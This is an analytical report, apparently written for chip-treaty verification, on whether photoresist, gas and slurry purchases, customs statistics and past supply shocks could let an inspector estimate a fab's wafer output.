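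National shares usually reflect where companies have their headquarters. ETO's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset*, which relies mostly on information from 2019, would count a French company as French even if it made everything in Asia. Similarly, the Japanese company JSR owns Inpria, an American developer of metal-oxide resist, so Inpria's sales would count as Japanese. Both headquarters and plant locations matter to an inspector, because head office probably holds the consolidated sales ledger, while the plant holds the batch and shipping records, and the two may be subject to different governments. CMC had 12 locations in North America and 9 in Southeast Asia when Entegris bought it.

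### Whether it helps to have so few suppliers

Three suppliers hold 90 per cent of the EUV resist market, so an inspector could collect nearly all the sales records from their head offices. Each sale would appear in both the supplier's books and the fab's, and any entries made before an agreement would have been written when there was no treaty to evade.

The inspector might not need records from all three suppliers. If one supplier provides all the resist for a single layer, its sales to that fab are enough for an estimate. If a fab buys from all three, the inspector would then lose the evidence only if all three refused to share their records.

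But all three companies have their headquarters in Japan, and a single instruction from the Japanese government could stop them all from sharing their sales records. The state also has direct influence over one of them, JSR, which the state-backed Japan Investment Corporation bought in 2024. Law360's *Mitsui Joins Bank To Buy Chip Materials Maker For $11.6B* reports that Mitsui Chemicals and the government-owned Development Bank of Japan now plan to buy JSR, which would reduce the state's role without ending it. State ownership might make it easier for Japan to give inspectors access to JSR's records, or to withhold it. Even a refusal by one company could be serious, because it would affect some fabs more than others. A fab that bought its EUV resist only from that company would not appear in the remaining records.

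Small sales are also hard to detect. The hidden run of 71,000 wafers needs about 710 litres of EUV resist. That would be worth about $340,000 at the average 2024 price of about $1,800 a gallon given by GII Research, a seller of market studies. No supplier's published accounts would reveal a sale of that size, so the inspector would need to check the ledger line by line. Delivery notes would be as important as invoices, because suppliers may send free samples for development work.

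On balance, supplier concentration helps the inspector as long as Japan cooperates. If it does not, the inspector loses most of the outside evidence on EUV resist and has to rely on the fab's own records.

### When deliveries and consumption don't match

A supplier's ledger may not show which fab received the material. If a resist maker sells through a distributor, its invoice names the distributor, which may hold the stock for months or divide it among several customers. The inspector then also needs the distributor's ledger, and must avoid counting the same litres twice. Lot numbers would help to match entries in the two ledgers.

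Some suppliers keep stock at the fab and own it until the fab takes it out of the store. The invoice date is then closer to the date of use, but the stock may be missing from the fab's books. The imaginary fab bought 42,000 litres of resist and consumed 40,000. If its suppliers had delivered 45,000 litres and still owned 3,000 of them at the end of the year, an inspector who combined the suppliers' delivery figure with the fab's own stock figure would calculate consumption of 43,000 litres and overestimate output by 45,000 wafers. Counting everything in the store, whoever owns it, removes the error.

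Gas made at the fab may leave no delivery record. TechInsights' *Electronic Gases Market Set to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (2026) notes that chipmakers are increasingly generating gases on site. A gas company may own and run the equipment for a fixed fee, so its invoices would be the same whether the fab was busy or idle. The inspector would need the generator's meter readings or records of raw material purchases, such as the hydrogen fluoride used to make fluorine.

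### China's own suppliers

A supplier's sales records are an independent check on a fab's own records only if the fab's government can't control the supplier. If a Chinese fab buys from a Chinese supplier, for example, the state could instruct both to falsify their records so that they match.

Foreign suppliers' sales records omit resist made in China, but this is still mostly a future problem. *三井并购JSR加速光刻胶供应链重构 国产替代逻辑升维* (2026), a short 中财网 news item that draws on brokers' research, puts domestic production at less than 1 per cent of China's ArF resist, with no domestic supply of EUV resist and about 90 per cent dependence on imports overall. If those figures are right, foreign suppliers' records would cover nearly all the immersion resist that Chinese fabs use, which matters most where a fab makes advanced chips without EUV. An omission of 1 per cent is small compared with the other errors,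 but it could be large at a single fab if all the domestic resist went there.

Chinese suppliers' share is likely to grow. Chen (2026), in *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan*, describes Chinese producers investing faster in advanced materials as the government pushes for self-sufficiency. Sugimoto (2026), in the Toyo Keizai article *フォトレジストに露光装置*, describes one of them, Shanghai Sinyang, which has worked on resist since about 2016 and received 11 million yuan in state subsidies for that work in 2025. So far it sells some KrF resist for older processes. If Chinese suppliers reached a tenth of the ArF market and their sales records were unavailable or false, an estimate based on foreign suppliers' records would miss about a tenth of the wafers.

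Sugimoto also describes Japanese suppliers in China as choosing between blending in as "domestic" producers and leaving. A company that moved production to China to qualify as domestic might move its batch and delivery records there too. Evidence could remain available outside China for longer further up the supply chain, because the brokers' research identifies resins and other raw materials as the main obstacle for Chinese resist makers. As long as they import those ingredients, someone outside China has a record of the sale.

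China already has ample NF₃ supply of its own. Mysteel's *China nitrogen trifluoride capacity rises 32% YoY by Nov* (2025) puts the country's capacity at 47,000 tonnes a year. Runxi planned to use 22 grams per wafer. Even at ten times that rate, the hidden run would need about 16 tonnes, which China's plants could make in three hours at full capacity. Foreign sales records would therefore be of little use for estimating a Chinese fab's use of the gas.

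### Supplier sales as an index of wafer output

Analysts can find suppliers' revenue in published accounts without seeing any invoices, but it can be a poor guide to growth in wafer output. In 2025 Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's sales rose by 17.9 per cent, while the area of silicon wafers shipped worldwide rose by 5.8 per cent. An analyst who assumed that wafer output grew as fast as the company's sales would have overestimated growth about threefold.

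Some of the difference arose because the company gained market share from its competitors. Worldwide resist sales, which exclude this effect, grew by 12.7 per cent to $3.08 billion. Dollar sales of resist per square metre of silicon therefore still rose by 6.5 per cent from the year before.

Part of that increase could be real growth in use. If a tenth of wafers took 70 coats each and the rest took 35, a 30 per cent rise in the number of 70-coat wafers and a 5.8 per cent rise in total wafers would increase the number of coats by 8 per cent. The rest of the increase in sales would have to come from higher prices, more expensive grades of resist or larger doses, which can't be separated using revenue alone. The Chinese news item on JSR reports that Japanese suppliers have been raising their prices for high-end resist sold to China.

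Over longer periods the index drifts much further. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo reports that its sales rose by 123 per cent over ten reporting periods, to ¥200.9 billion in 2024. The area of silicon shipped worldwide grew by less than a fifth over roughly the same years. A weaker yen explains some of the gap, but the number of steps per wafer also rose. For 2024, the company compares its sales growth of 23.8 per cent with growth of 19.7 per cent in the chip market. Those figures are closer, but both measure money, so the comparison does not show how well sales track wafer output.

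Volume figures avoid the price problem if they are reliable. GII Research puts world production of EUV resist in 2024 at about 97,000 gallons, or 367,000 litres. That would be enough for 37 million wafers at the 10 millilitres per wafer assumed earlier. Epoch AI estimates about 3.8 million wafers at the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes for 2025. Memory chips, development work and waste account for some of the excess, and real doses may be larger. But even at 1.5 millilitres a coat, there would be enough resist for 12 million wafers.

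The volume may be wrong. Multiplying it by the price gives a market of about $175 million, but a tenth of the volume at ten times the price would give the same total. A plausible revenue figure is therefore no evidence that the volume is right. An inspector would want to get the volume in litres from the suppliers' own ledgers.

Buying better market data might not provide an independent check on a fab's declared capacity. The industry association SEMI sells regional data on volumes and supplier shares for the acids and solvents that fabs use, but it bases these figures partly on its own analysis of fab capacity, so the check would be partly circular.

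### What a government can compel

A government with the necessary legal power can require suppliers and fabs to hand over their records. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to send a mandatory survey to about 200 organisations that design, make or distribute chips in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) reports 194 responses, covering an estimated 95 per cent of the chip revenue of US-based companies and 63 per cent of chip sales worldwide.

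Several of the questions were close to what an inspector would ask. Companies had to report the location and capacity of their facilities, their stocks of key inputs and their leading suppliers. They also identified the materials they had trouble obtaining, and NF₃ was among the six gases they mentioned most often. The bureau's list of topics does not include the quantity of each material bought or used, which is the most important figure for a mass balance. Adding that question would be a small change to the form, but answering it would add significantly to the companies' workload.

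A request for voluntary comments brings in much less information. When the bureau asked for comments on supply risks in 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) described up to 300 manufacturing inputs and more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region held over 65 per cent of the world market. Those figures help a government find bottlenecks, but they can't show what any one fab bought.

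The survey legally applied only to companies operating in the United States, including foreign-owned ones. Twelve respondents had Japanese parent companies, 10 had Taiwanese parents and 6 had Chinese parents. But some foreign chipmakers answered only for their American sales offices, so the survey did not cover their fabs abroad. Collecting the responses also took about seven months, longer than the 120 days that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for finding and registering AI chips.

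The bureau left materials suppliers for a later survey. Such a survey could probably obtain slurry records from Entegris, an American company. Inspectors would need the Japanese government to issue a similar order to get the photoresist records held in Tokyo.

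## What import and export statistics can and cannot separate

Customs authorities record the weight and value of nearly everything that crosses a border, and many countries publish monthly totals that an analyst can read without a supplier's consent. But governments designed the product codes mainly for setting import duties, and the codes for photoresist cover so many products that an analyst can't convert the published weights into a wafer count.

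### How the codes group the materials

Nearly all countries classify traded goods under the Harmonized System. The first six digits of a code mean the same thing in all of them, and each country can add more digits. Photoresist comes under 3707.90, for photographic chemicals other than sensitising emulsions.

| Tariff | Code for chip resist | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| International | 3707.90 | All photographic chemicals except sensitising emulsions |
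| China | 3707.90.90.10 | Photoresist of every kind |
| Japan | 3707.90-000 | The same as the international code |
| South Korea | 3707.90.10.10 | Preparations for making semiconductors |
| United States | 3707.90.32.90 | Photoresist and other photographic preparations |

The Chinese code for photoresist is not divided by grade or use, according to the tariff site Treayo, so its totals combine resist for chips with resist for displays and circuit boards. China gives other photographic chemicals a neighbouring code, which probably keeps most developers out of the resist total. Japan uses a single code for resist and these other chemicals, according to the Japanese lookup service webTARIFF. Korea's list is the most useful to an inspector because it has separate lines for semiconductors, OLED displays and products such as fixers and toners, but the semiconductor line combines EUV resist with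 the cheapest grades.

The American code comes from U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Internal Advice Request No. 06/023; Classification of positive and negative photoresists* (2006). The agency had already put dry film resist, which manufacturers use mainly for circuit boards, under the same code in *The tariff classification of Accuimage dry film resist from Korea* (2005).

Classification can also require judgement. American customs classified Japanese chipmaking resists under 3707.90.30 in *Photoresists* (1990) and reached the same result in *Reconsideration of Headquarters Ruling Letter (HRL) 085914* (1991), where one issue was the difference between an emulsion and a solution. A country that treated resist as an emulsion would record it under 3707.10 instead.

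Products other than chip resist make up much of the trade under customs code 3707.90. *Chemical preparations for photographic uses, nes*, a page on the trade data site OEC, puts world trade under the code at $6.34 billion in 2022, about twice the worldwide sales of chip resist in 2025. OEC also names Xerox among the leading shippers of photographic chemicals from Japan to the United States, which suggests that the total includes copier toner.

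Gases and slurry have similar problems. The six-digit codes below apply in China, Japan, Korea and the United States, but each country may subdivide them.

| Material | International code | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen trifluoride | 2812.90 | Other halogen compounds of non-metals, such as the sulphur hexafluoride in electrical switchgear |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | 2826.19 | Many other fluorides, such as sodium fluoride |
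| Silane | 2850.00 | Other hydrides, and nitrides, silicides and borides |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | 2903.49 | Other fluorinated hydrocarbons |
| Polishing slurry | 3405.90 or 3824.99 | Polishes for other uses, or miscellaneous chemical products |

Slurry has two possible codes because its classification can depend on what it contains and how a customs authority interprets the headings.

### Chinese resist imports in 2026

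In the summer of 2026 a rumour spread in China that Japan's four main photoresist makers had stopped taking Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist. A Taiwanese commentary, 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓　日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), checked the rumour against Chinese customs data and reported that China had imported 21,100 tonnes from Japan under the resist code between January and May, slightly more than in the same months a year earlier.

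Shi (2026), in *日本，不敢断供光刻胶*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites the same customs authority for monthly totals of 1,622, 1,495, 1,958, 1,910 and 1,939 tonnes, which add up to 8,924 tonnes. The Taiwanese figure, from 愛傳媒, is 2.4 times as large. It may include other countries or other photographic chemicals, but 愛傳媒 gives no monthly breakdown that would help explain the difference. Shi's figure is therefore the better one to use until someone checks both against the original table.

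Japanese export statistics could help settle the matter. Japan's export code covers all resist as well as other chemicals, so the weight Japan records as going to China and Hong Kong should normally be at least as large as China's resist imports from Japan. If Japan recorded far less than 21,100 tonnes for those months, the Taiwanese figure would almost certainly be wrong.

Neither figure can be chip resist alone. A litre of resist weighs about a kilogram, and the worked example assumed 60 millilitres per wafer, so 21,100 tonnes would be enough for about 350 million wafers. SEMI (2026) reports that world silicon shipments in 2025 were 12,973 million square inches, equivalent to 118 million 300 mm wafers. If the 21,100 tonnes were all chip resist, China would have imported enough from one country in five months to process three years of the world's silicon. Shi's lower figure would still cover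 about 149 million wafers, or 15 months of world supply.

The figure of 60 millilitres was invented, but a more accurate one would not solve the problem. SEMI's figures for the second quarter of 2026 imply that suppliers shipped enough silicon for about 52 million 300 mm wafers between January and May. Shi puts China's share of world resist demand at 28 per cent in 2024. If China processed the same share of the silicon, each wafer processed there would have needed over 600 millilitres of Japanese resist, more than ten times the assumed amount.

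India's imports of photographic chemicals also can't be treated as chip resist alone. Ximpex's *Chemical Preparations for Photographic Uses*, a compilation of trade data, lists 1,228,224 units, apparently kilograms, from Japan in 2024. That much chip resist would be enough for 20 million wafers, but India had no large commercial fab at the time.

Much of China's imported resist probably goes to display and circuit board factories. The broker Founder Securities describes mainland China as the centre of world panel manufacturing and says that its OLED makers still depend heavily on foreign resist (*光刻材料全链条国产提速 高端品进入规模化交付新阶段*, 2026). A single sheet of glass in a large display plant can measure 2.2 by 2.5 metres, the area of 78 wafers of 300 mm diameter. Chip packaging also uses resist, and Founder Securities expects that demand to grow quickly as manufacturers stack more memory chips.

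### Why total weight is a poor guide to advanced resist

Founder Securities estimates that a 7 nm process can have more than 35 layers that need immersion resist. At 1.5 millilitres a coat, 35 layers take about 53 millilitres per wafer, so a fab starting 50,000 such wafers a month needs 2.6 tonnes of immersion resist a month. Shi's monthly totals for China's imports range from 1,495 to 1,958 tonnes. China's total would still rise if that fab's deliveries stopped completely and all other imports rose by 0.2 per cent. The hidden run of 71,000 wafers would need about 4 tonnes of resist of all kinds, or 0.05 per cent of the five-month total.

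Shi sees no sudden drop in the monthly totals and concludes that the rumour was false. This is a good argument against the larger claims. In one version of the rumour, imports of semiconductor-grade resist fell by 95 per cent to 111.3 tonnes in the first quarter, which implies about 2,200 tonnes a year earlier. A loss of 2,100 tonnes should be visible in a quarterly total of 5,075 tonnes, unless imports of other resist rose steeply at the same time. An anonymous post on a Chinese stock forum said customs had recorded a total of only 40 to 50 tonnes for April and May together, whereas Shi's figure for those two months is 3,849 tonnes.

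The total weight is not evidence against the narrower claim that ArF imports had stopped, because ArF quantities are too small to change it much. 愛傳媒 argues that new ArF orders had fallen almost to zero while cheaper grades kept the total up. The customs data are consistent with that, but also with normal trade in ArF resist. An absence of EUV resist would be less surprising because, as 愛傳媒 points out, China still lacks the machines that use it.

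### What Japan restricted in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented Japanese measure concerns knowledge of how to make photoresist. According to *日本新增5项对华出口管制，中国产业界这次还怕吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, Japan has since 2024 been building a list of technologies, including photoresist, that companies must report before transferring them abroad. A company must notify the economy ministry before signing a transfer contract, even with its own foreign subsidiary, and wait at least 30 days. The ministry can then require a licence. In August 2026 Japan added five technologies, including solder resist, a protective coating for circuit boards.

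This rule doesn't stop a Japanese company from shipping resist to China. It may even help analysts who rely on trade data, because a company that finds it harder to move production to China will probably keep exporting from Japan, where customs officials record every shipment.

The evidence for controls on the resist itself is weaker and contradictory. 愛傳媒 reports that in November 2025 Japan put ArF and EUV resist under case-by-case licensing and lengthened reviews from 30 to 90 days. It adds that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and other suppliers voluntarily extended their checks on older grades in December. 中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026) repeats the licensing claim. Neither article quotes the order, and 愛傳媒 also says that resist is not on Japan's list of banned exports to China. Shi reviews Japan's chip export controls from 2023 to 2025 and finds that none included resist.

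On 3 December 2025, TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) described rumours of tighter controls. Shi mentions reports that Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, denied the same day that exports had stopped. His denial does not rule out tighter controls, because exports could continue under slower licensing. 愛傳媒 found no announcement from any of the four companies about the cut-off rumoured in 2026.

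A complete halt therefore looks very unlikely, while stricter licensing of advanced grades is possible but unconfirmed. An inspector could check the text of Japan's export control order in an afternoon, but would need the ministry's own records to find out whether officials were approving licences more slowly.

### Price per kilogram as a sign of grade

Advanced resist costs far more than the ordinary kind, so the average price of a country's imports contains some information about grade. The price per kilogram, which economists call the unit value, is the declared value divided by the weight. If imports consist of an ordinary grade at price p₁ and an advanced grade at price p₂, and the average is p, the advanced share of the weight is

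x = (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Suppose China imports 1,800 tonnes of photoresist in a month at an average of $59 a kilogram. If ordinary resist costs $50 a kilogram and advanced resist $500, the advanced share is 2 per cent by weight, or 36 tonnes. Now suppose the advanced shipments stop and ordinary imports rise by 3 per cent. An analyst watching only the total weight would see a rise of about 1 per cent and miss the change, but the average price would fall by 15 per cent, to $50.

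The method needs an accurate price for the ordinary grade. If that price is really $55, the advanced share is 0.9 per cent instead of 2, so an error of about 10 per cent in the price more than doubles the estimate. A general price increase could also hide the change. In the example, a rise of just 18 per cent in the price of ordinary resist would bring the average back to $59. 钛媒体's *海外光刻胶涨价潮起，国产验证周期从1-2年缩至6-12月* reported in September 2026 that the big Japanese resist makers had announced price increases. Exchange-rate changes would have a similar effect, although comparing prices in yen would remove part of it.

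Prices support the view that most of the weight is not advanced resist. Trading Economics' *Japan Exports to China* puts all photographic goods, including film, at $1.74 billion in 2025. If Shi's monthly tonnage was typical of the year, even that entire sum would average only about $80 a kilogram. EUV resist averaged roughly $475 a litre, according to GII Research. India paid about $10 a kilogram for imports from Japan, and its other main suppliers' prices ranged from about $2 for Singapore to $15 for South Korea.

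Unit values might reveal a nationwide change in advanced imports, but they are too coarse to show a change at a single fab. If the fab that needs 2.6 tonnes of immersion resist a month stopped buying it, the average unit value in the example would fall by about 1 per cent, which is often less than ordinary movements in the exchange rate.

### Comparing the two countries' records

Analysts can also check an importer's figures against its trading partner's. In 2023 China recorded $1.15 billion of imports from Japan under heading 3707, according to Trading Economics' *China Imports from Japan of Chemical Preparations and Unmixed Products*. That is 33 per cent more than the $863 million of exports to China that Japan recorded, according to Trading Economics' *Japan Exports of chemical preparations and unmixed products*. OEC gives a third figure, $1.02 billion.

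The gap for photographic chemicals is about normal when compared with the gap for all goods, although the years differ, so it is not a sign of concealment. The University of International Business and Economics (2026), in *中日货物贸易月度监测报告*, reports that China imported $148.4 billion of goods from Japan in the first 11 months of 2025. Japan recorded $120.5 billion of exports to China for the entire year. If December matched the average of the earlier months, China's total would be 34 per cent above Japan's.

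Hong Kong could account for much of the difference between Japan's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Japan. Japan's finance ministry (財務省) lists exports to Hong Kong separately from exports to China in *令和8年5月分貿易統計（確報）* (2026). In May 2026, exports to Hong Kong were 29 per cent as large as those to China. When goods sent to Hong Kong continue to the mainland, China can record them as imports from Japan even though Japan recorded Hong Kong as the destination. Freight and insurance account for another part of the gap, because China includes them in its import values and Japan leaves them out of its export values.

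Comparing weights would avoid the problem of freight costs, and both countries count these products in kilograms. Timing would still cause small differences, though they hardly matter over a year. Japan dates an export by the day the ship or aircraft leaves, so goods that leave at the end of May may enter China's figures in June.

Mirror statistics are most useful when an importing country falsifies its figures or stops publishing them, because the exporting countries' records are still available. An inspector could then add up exports from Japan, Korea, the United States and other producers. But the total would be only as specific as those countries' customs codes, and Japan, the largest exporter, has no separate code for photoresist.

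### Shipment records and third countries

Records of individual shipments are much more informative than monthly totals. TradeInt's *Chile Import Data for Photographic Chemical Preparations Under HS Code 370790*, a sales page for such data, lists the exporter, importer, origin, value, weight and ports among the fields in a full record. The importer's name could show whether a delivery went to a display factory or a fab. The price of a single shipment also indicates grade better than a national average, which can mix a few expensive bottles with tonnes of cheap resist.

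Coverage is uneven, however. TradeInt's Chilean records come from bills of lading, the documents carriers issue for cargo, and name Fujifilm and Canon. TradeInt's *China Export Data for Photographic Chemical Preparations Under HS Code 370790* lists shipments to the United States. An inspector would need records of resist entering China, and the most important shipments may go by air, since advanced resist is light, expensive and perishable. In addition, the importer may be a distributor.

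Monthly data by place of export, which OEC has for Japan, could be a substitute. If a resist plant sent all its products through one airport, the figures for that airport would exclude toner and display resist shipped through other places. The analyst would first need to know which route the plant used, and a change of route could look like a change in production.

Routing through third countries makes the totals harder to interpret. A buyer who wanted to avoid Japanese controls could order through a trader in Singapore. Japan would then record an export to Singapore, and China would record an import from Japan or Singapore, depending on what the trader declared. Shi suggests that Chinese fabs could legally buy from Korean manufacturers instead. Imports from Japan would then fall even though the fabs were using as much resist as before, so an analyst has to add up imports from every country.

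A sudden rise in exports to a country with few fabs is a warning sign of rerouting. Japan's exports of photographic chemicals to Vietnam grew by 259 per cent between 2022 and 2023, an increase of $35.3 million, according to OEC. Vietnam had no commercial wafer fab at the time, but it has many electronics factories, and the extra shipments may have been toner or resist for circuit boards. The trade code does not separate these products, so an inspector would have to ask the companies involved.

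### Missing figures and materials made at home

Published data can be late or incomplete without any intent to deceive. Japan released its detailed figures for May 2026 on 30 July. Many countries also withhold details that would reveal a single company's business, and may put the trade into a general category. In Trading Economics' breakdown of Japan's exports to China in 2025, goods "not specified according to kind" come to $8.02 billion, more than four times the value of all photographic goods. If a government moved its resist trade into such a category, that category's total would hardly change.

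Customs records also omit anything a country makes and uses itself. If d is the share of its resist that a country makes at home, total use can be estimated by subtracting any exports from imports and dividing by (1 − d). For China, estimates of d vary widely. Founder Securities cites an industry association's figures of 20 to 25 per cent for g-line and i-line resist and about 3 per cent for KrF. Shi puts KrF above 15 per cent in 2025, which, for the same imports, gives an estimate of total KrF use 14 per cent higher than the association's figure does. For g-line and i-line resist, 愛傳媒 gives a domestic share above 60 per cent, which would double the estimate.

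A rising domestic share of supply can also look like falling production in import statistics. If China's share of its own KrF supply rose from 3 to 15 per cent while its fabs used the same amount, imports would fall by 12 per cent. Trade disputes can cause sharper shifts. 三立新聞網's *日本抗議中國限制二氯矽烷進口 憂影響日企* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China required importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas for depositing silicon films, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent in an anti-dumping case. Japan protested, according to Japan Today's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. If imports of the gas from Japan now fall, it is most likely because Chinese fabs have found other suppliers.

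Import data could be most complete for ArF resist, because China makes so little of its own. China would need a separate customs line for this grade, which it could add without changing the international code, as Korea did for semiconductor resist. A government that wanted to hide chip production would have little reason to add that line, but Japan could add the same one to its export statistics.

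## What supply disruptions show about substitution and stockpiles

A supply disruption can test the link between purchases and wafer output because it changes what fabs buy for reasons unrelated to chip demand. If imports reliably measured output, a country whose imports of an essential chemical suddenly halved would soon make about half as many wafers. South Korea had a similar disruption in 2019, which is by far the best measured case.

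### Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for every shipment to South Korea of three materials: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a plastic used mainly in displays). Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, notes that Japan never blocked exports. Japan eased the rule for photoresist in December 2019 and lifted the controls in June 2023. Korean buyers reacted only to the threat of a cutoff, and their reaction differed for each material.

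The table gives Kim's figures for the value of imports from Japan, where 1.00 is the monthly average from January 2018 to June 2019.

| Material | Japan's share of imports before | July 2019 | July–December 2019 | July 2019–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.6% | 1.92 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 1.09 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

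An analyst who converted July's resist imports into wafers would have concluded that Korean output had almost doubled. Two months later imports had dropped by 66 per cent, and they stayed low for about six months. Kim probably measured that drop from the July peak, which would leave imports at about 65 per cent of normal. Average imports from July to December were within 1 per cent of normal, so a drop to 34 per cent of normal would fit only if August imports had exceeded the July peak. If Kim did measure from the peak, buyers built up about 1.3 months of extra stock in July and August and used it by the end of the year.

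Samsung also obtained six to ten months' supply of resist from a Belgian company, which Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, identify as a joint venture between JSR and imec. They estimate that Korea's imports of resist and polyimide from Belgium rose by 445 per cent. This looks like a change of supplier in customs data, even though JSR partly owned the Belgian company.

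Hydrogen fluoride imports changed much more. Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of the chemical to South Korea with its exports to other countries and of other products. They estimate that exports to South Korea fell by 87.9 per cent in value and 97.5 per cent in quantity. These estimates imply that the average price per kilogram rose almost fivefold, perhaps because exporters completed the paperwork only for the purest grades.

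Imports from other countries did not make up the loss. Kim's figures for Japan's share imply that Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride fell by about half in value. Makioka and Zhang estimate that imports rose by 282 per cent from the United States and 144 per cent from Taiwan, but both started from a low base. Applied to 2018 imports, these increases would replace less than a quarter of the lost Japanese supply. Korean producers probably supplied much of the rest. In January 2020 the government announced that a local firm could mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and in September Samsung said it had begun using domestic material in part of its process. Both dates are too late to explain the second half of 2019, when fabs may have relied on stocks, lower use or existing domestic suppliers.

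Neither study measures wafer output. The closest measure is the value of chip exports, in which Makioka and Zhang found no noticeable change. They estimate that chip exports to China fell by 14 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 32 per cent fall to an 8 per cent rise. Chip output is therefore unlikely to have halved along with hydrogen fluoride imports, but a loss of a tenth or more could have gone unnoticed. Makioka and Zhang also found that Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China increased sixfold, and suggest that Korean firms moved some production there.

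An estimate of Korean output based on hydrogen fluoride imports would therefore have been wrong by a factor of about two, and one based on a single month's resist imports by nearly as much. Kim explains the difference between the two materials by noting that the risk of a refused licence encourages buyers to stockpile, while the extra paperwork encourages them to buy elsewhere. In Kim's model, which effect is stronger depends mainly on how much the buyer already relies on the threatened supplier. Korea got nearly all its resist from Japan, so it stockpiled resist, but it already had other sources of hydrogen fluoride and switched to them.

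Kim also applied the model to chipmaking materials that Japan had not restricted. Imports of some of them followed the predicted pattern, which suggests that buyers were preparing for wider controls. An inspector therefore can't assume that a dispute affects purchases of only the restricted materials.

### Neon after the invasion of Ukraine, 2022

In March 2022 Ukraine's two leading producers of neon for lithography lasers, Ingas and Cryoin, stopped work. According to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022), they supplied 45 to 54 per cent of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, and chipmakers used about 540 tonnes a year. SPIE's *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time* gives Ingas's pre-war output as 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month. That is 160 to 220 tonnes a year, or 30 to 40 per cent of chipmakers' use if all of it was semiconductor-grade.

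World silicon wafer shipments rose by about 4 per cent in 2022, according to SEMI. If chip production had fallen in proportion to neon supply, it would have dropped by about half once stocks ran out. Shipments include wafers that fabs put into storage, but a drop that large would still have shown in the total.

Stocks covered the first few months. ChannelNews' *Shortages Helped Chipmakers Stockpile For Ukraine War* reports that after two years of pandemic shortages the largest chipmakers held reserves of up to three months. If a fab has S months of stock and loses a fraction f of its supply, the stock lasts

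T = S / f

months at the old rate of use. A three-month stock therefore lasts six months when half the supply disappears. An analyst watching only deliveries during those six months would report half the true number of wafers.

After that, fabs needed new supply or lower consumption. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, warned of effects throughout the electronics industry if stocks ran out before production expanded elsewhere. It pointed to the air separation plants at steel mills, which produce rare gases as by-products. The Royal Society of Chemistry describes China as already a significant supplier, mentions a South Korean steelmaker that had set up new production in January 2022, and discusses recycling. These accounts don't give enough quantities to show how much of the gap each source filled.

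Ukraine's rare-gas prices had jumped once before, in 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea. The average export price rose from $51 per cubic metre in 2014 to $174 in 2015, then fell to $67 by 2017, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC). Converting the 2015 export value to volume at the 2014 price would have overestimated the volume more than threefold. The trade code also covers krypton and xenon, so part of the price change may reflect a different mix of gases.

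### Tungsten hexafluoride and dichlorosilane, 2026

China controls most of the world's tungsten, the raw material for tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆). It put tungsten products under export control in February 2025, and in January 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use goods to Japan's military users. Shi Yanhong (2026), in *日本停产六氟化钨反转？*, a commentary on Huxiu, reports that China then exported no high-purity tungsten powder to Japan from February to April. Ma (2026), in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?*, cites a smaller drop, with Japan's April imports of tungsten from China 50 per cent below the 2025 monthly average. The two figures are compatible because the second appears to cover more products.

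Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka Kogyo and Central Glass, together make 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes of WF₆ a year, about a quarter of world output, according to TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026). The article also repeats a report that both companies would permanently stop production in July. Shi Yanhong traces that claim to a Korean trade report that said only that Japanese suppliers were preparing to cut output. Kanto Denka told investors on 8 June that it could still buy tungsten, including recycled material and supplies from other countries, and would not have to stop production. *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026) reported in July that the gas was still available.

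The shock therefore hit the gas makers' raw material, and no published figure shows that fabs bought less gas. Kanto Denka reported in its May 2026 results briefing that its speciality gas sales volumes rose in the year to March, and attributed the rise to chipmakers running their fabs harder. Some customers may also have been stocking up.

TrendForce, citing Chinese customs, gives an average price of $149.79 a kilogram in April 2026, 204 per cent higher than in March but only 28 per cent higher than a year earlier. Those percentages imply about $49 in March and $117 in April 2025. Such large swings suggest that the mix of grades changed as well as the market price.

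It is also too early to say whether wafer output suffered. Judging by SEMI's figures, silicon shipments between January and May 2026 were about 6 per cent above the 2025 rate, but this period may be too early to show any effect, because the Japanese suppliers expected their stocks to last until May or June. *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (Liang, 2026) describes low stocks across the industry in June. *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026) reported in September that demand was still surging as memory makers added capacity. A large fall in output is therefore unlikely, although these reports do not measure output directly.

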